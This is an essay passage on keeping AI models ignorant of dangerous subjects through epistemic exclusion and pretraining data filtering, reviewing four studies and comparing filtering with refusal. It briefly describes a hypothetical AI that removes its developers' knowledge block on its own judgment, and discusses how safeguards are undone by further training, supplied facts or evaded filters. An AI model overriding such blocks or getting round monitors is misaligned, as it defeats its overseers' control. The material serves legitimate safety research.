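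In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described STEM AI, an AI trained only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about other subjects. Like the behaviourist genie, it should be bad at deceiving people because its training would teach it so little about them.

It would also be bad at most office work, and its developers would have to give up nearly all the writing that language models learn from. Even scientific papers reveal a fair amount about people, since scientists use them to argue with rivals, thank funders and describe experiments on volunteers. Purely formal problems, like those Dalrymple and colleagues would use to train an AI to write proofs (section 5), would reveal much less.

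### Working out what was left out

All these designs need what Yudkowsky calls an epistemic exclusion, which stops an AI from modelling some part of reality. GreaterWrong's *Epistemic exclusion*, a page he last edited in 2015, describes the problem of building an AI that predicts everything else in the world well but never knows what is in your basement. This is hard because most facts are linked to many others. If there is a freezer in the basement, an AI will predict the household's electricity bill better by assuming an extra 100 watts of unexplained consumption, and that assumption gives it much of the benefit of knowing about the freezer. Yudkowsky expects simple attempts at exclusion to produce substitutes like this for the excluded knowledge.

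Yudkowsky's mathematical example is an AI that must never know whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111 or adding up the digits of 333, because their sum, 9, shows that the number is divisible by 3. He says an imperfect exclusion may be good enough in practice. Some exclusions should be easier than others. Arbital suggests that an AI could ignore alien civilisations without damaging the rest of its knowledge, because nobody has seen any.

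Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of inference in language models in 2024. In one experiment, they gave a model further training only on the distances between known cities and one unnamed city. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. The inference was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

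Deleting every statement of a fact may not keep a model from learning it. However, the model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to work out that the unnamed city was Paris. Reconstructing an entire missing subject would be much harder.

A capable AI might also try to remove the exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI that notices it has trouble thinking about distant superintelligences. Its makers probably put the block there to protect it, but it can't rule out that a hostile superintelligence did, so it removes the block to be safe. The essay presents this as only one scenario, and it requires an AI that can inspect and change its own thinking. A model that has never read about a subject has no block to remove, though it might notice the gap and look the subject up.

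### Four experiments with training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Since August 2025, four teams have published attempts to stop a model from learning about a subject at this stage.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, did the same for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, steered knowledge of biology into a small part of the network and then deleted that part. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual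 medical words and phrases and left the rest of each document in place.

Shilov and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, used ordinary biology and medicine as stand-ins for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to do well on tests of dangerous knowledge, with or without filtering.

| Experiment | Largest model | Loss in the subject | Loss elsewhere | Resistance to further training | Facts supplied in the prompt |
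| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Down to chance on the harder test format | None observed | Up to 10,000 steps | Restored the ability |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (chance is 25%) | None significant | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Worse prediction across biology text | Equivalent to losing 5–6% of training computation | 350 steps, against 50 for unlearning | Not tested, but expected to restore it |
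| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as much text as unlearning | Not tested |

Unlearning, shown in the last two rows for comparison, means training a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Step counts can't be compared between rows because the models, subjects and amounts of text per step differ.

### Removing documents

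O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University filtered training documents in two stages. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 biology documents. A small language model then decided whether to remove each flagged document. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed all flagged documents, between 8% and 9.5% of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

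The researchers first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would score 25%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on chosen topics, lowered scores slightly more.

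Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training did. Even training on unrelated text soon made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models stayed ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't very much and that a few thousand more would cost an attacker little. They expect attackers to struggle instead to find good training material. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost their creators over $200,000 to build.

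Filtering did not stop models from using facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with deliberately false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents taught the models enough about how biology is written to exploit shortcuts in the tests. If so, part of the rise didn't reflect real knowledge, which shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is ignorant.

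Chen and colleagues report that their filter reduced harmful knowledge by 33%, but the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. It scored 8.7 points above chance, and the filtered model scored 5.8. The classifier that was most accurate in preliminary tests needed too much compute to run on all the data, so they used it as a second stage after one that needed less. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filter. The preliminary tests had used AI-written documents, which may have been too unlike real ones.

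### Giving the knowledge a place to go

Removing documents works badly when the labels are wrong. An article about a famine may explain a plant disease, and a filter that misses it lets the model learn from it. Shilov and colleagues try to limit this damage by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the larger experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training treats each document according to its label:

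1. If the document is clearly about biology, only the reserved part learns from it.
2. If it clearly isn't, the reserved part is switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. If the label is uncertain, the whole network learns as usual.

At the end, the developers set the reserved part to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes because an unlabelled biology article mostly changes the part of the network that already deals with biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

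On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either of two ordinary filters. One filter removed only articles classified as biology, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. But with further training, models from the method and from the stricter filter both took 350 steps to match an unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect how well they could do a task.

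### Removing words

Rathi and Radford filter more finely. If a newspaper story about farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, they filter out only the medical words. A small classifier labels every token using the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" could refer to medicine or computers. They then either leave the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or also replace them with a blank marker.

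The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with blanks also answered far fewer common health questions correctly, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The scores of the model trained with blanks didn't noticeably fall outside biology and medicine.

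These results are some evidence that models can't easily infer a removed subject from related ones. The models had read plenty of biology, which is closely related to medicine, but still scored near chance on two medical exams. Small amounts of text that the filter misses can matter, though. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. When they deliberately added errors to their own labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

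It isn't clear how well these methods would work in much larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues' method leaked less as models grew from 8 million to 64 million. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues also cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of corrupted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of mislabelled documents, a larger training set would require a more accurate filter. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, so I would give the favourable trend little weight until somebody tests it at that scale.

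### Ignorance and refusal

Most public chatbots rely on refusal instead. Developers train the model to decline certain requests and often add filters that screen questions and answers, but the knowledge stays in the model. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the data-filtering work, calls such safeguards fragile and plausible only where people use the model through an interface that its developer monitors. Anyone who downloads an open model can change it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

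Even on a closed model, the safeguards have to work every time. A model trained to refuse questions about cyberattacks may still know how to carry one out, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways past the filters on closed models. A model kept ignorant of cyberattacks has much less ability to help with one if its filters fail.

Training a model to refuse is more flexible than keeping it ignorant. A developer can change the rules for refusal after release or apply different ones to different users, but must decide whether to filter pretraining data before months of expensive training. A model can also refuse a request that supplies all the necessary facts, which ignorance doesn't protect against.

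Filtering can work together with training a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blanks refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because it only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to make them refuse one and discuss the other.

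Filtering also seems better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while rudeness and compliance with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts.

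If they are right, filtering is unlikely to produce a behaviourist genie. Their word list caught less than a tenth of documents, whereas almost everything people write reveals something about how people think. Chen and colleagues suggest removing only research papers that describe how an AI might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. This is much more practical, but a model that understood people well might think of the same strategies by itself.

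### When useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

The same facts can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. The test that O'Brien and colleagues used includes questions about viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in testing, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At that rate, a filter would discard more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

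O'Brien and colleagues reduced the damage by replacing the removed documents with other scientific text that the classifier had approved. Their models lost little on school and college biology tests, but these consist mostly of textbook questions, and a specialist would probably notice gaps that they don't reveal. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia, the stricter of two filters removed more biology but also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

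Developers can get round this by making two versions, an ignorant one for the public and a knowledgeable one for approved researchers. Shilov and colleagues' method produces both in a single training run, because developers can keep a copy of the model from before the deletion. Rathi and Radford suggest adding the missing material back for trusted users, which they expect to be reasonably cheap for a developer. O'Brien and colleagues would let trusted users connect the filtered model to a restricted database, where its ability to use supplied facts becomes an advantage. In each case, safety depends partly on who gets access and whether anybody steals the fuller version.

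A harder objection is that an AI with a search engine can look up whatever its developers removed. Developers would then have to monitor what it reads and writes, and monitoring good enough to stop this might make filtering unnecessary. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the AI would add little. That underrates an assistant that can find, combine and explain scattered papers. Rathi and Radford's better answer is that an ignorant model has to do more of its reasoning where a monitor can detect it. An open model running on somebody else's computer may have no monitor at all, so filtering is much more valuable there.

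Even without search, a sufficiently capable AI might discover the missing facts for itself, as people once did. This would be difficult where the facts came from years of laboratory work, as with the behaviour of a particular virus. It would be easier in computer security, where finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Developers could remove accounts of past attacks from the training data, but a model that was still an excellent programmer could probably work out many of those attacks.
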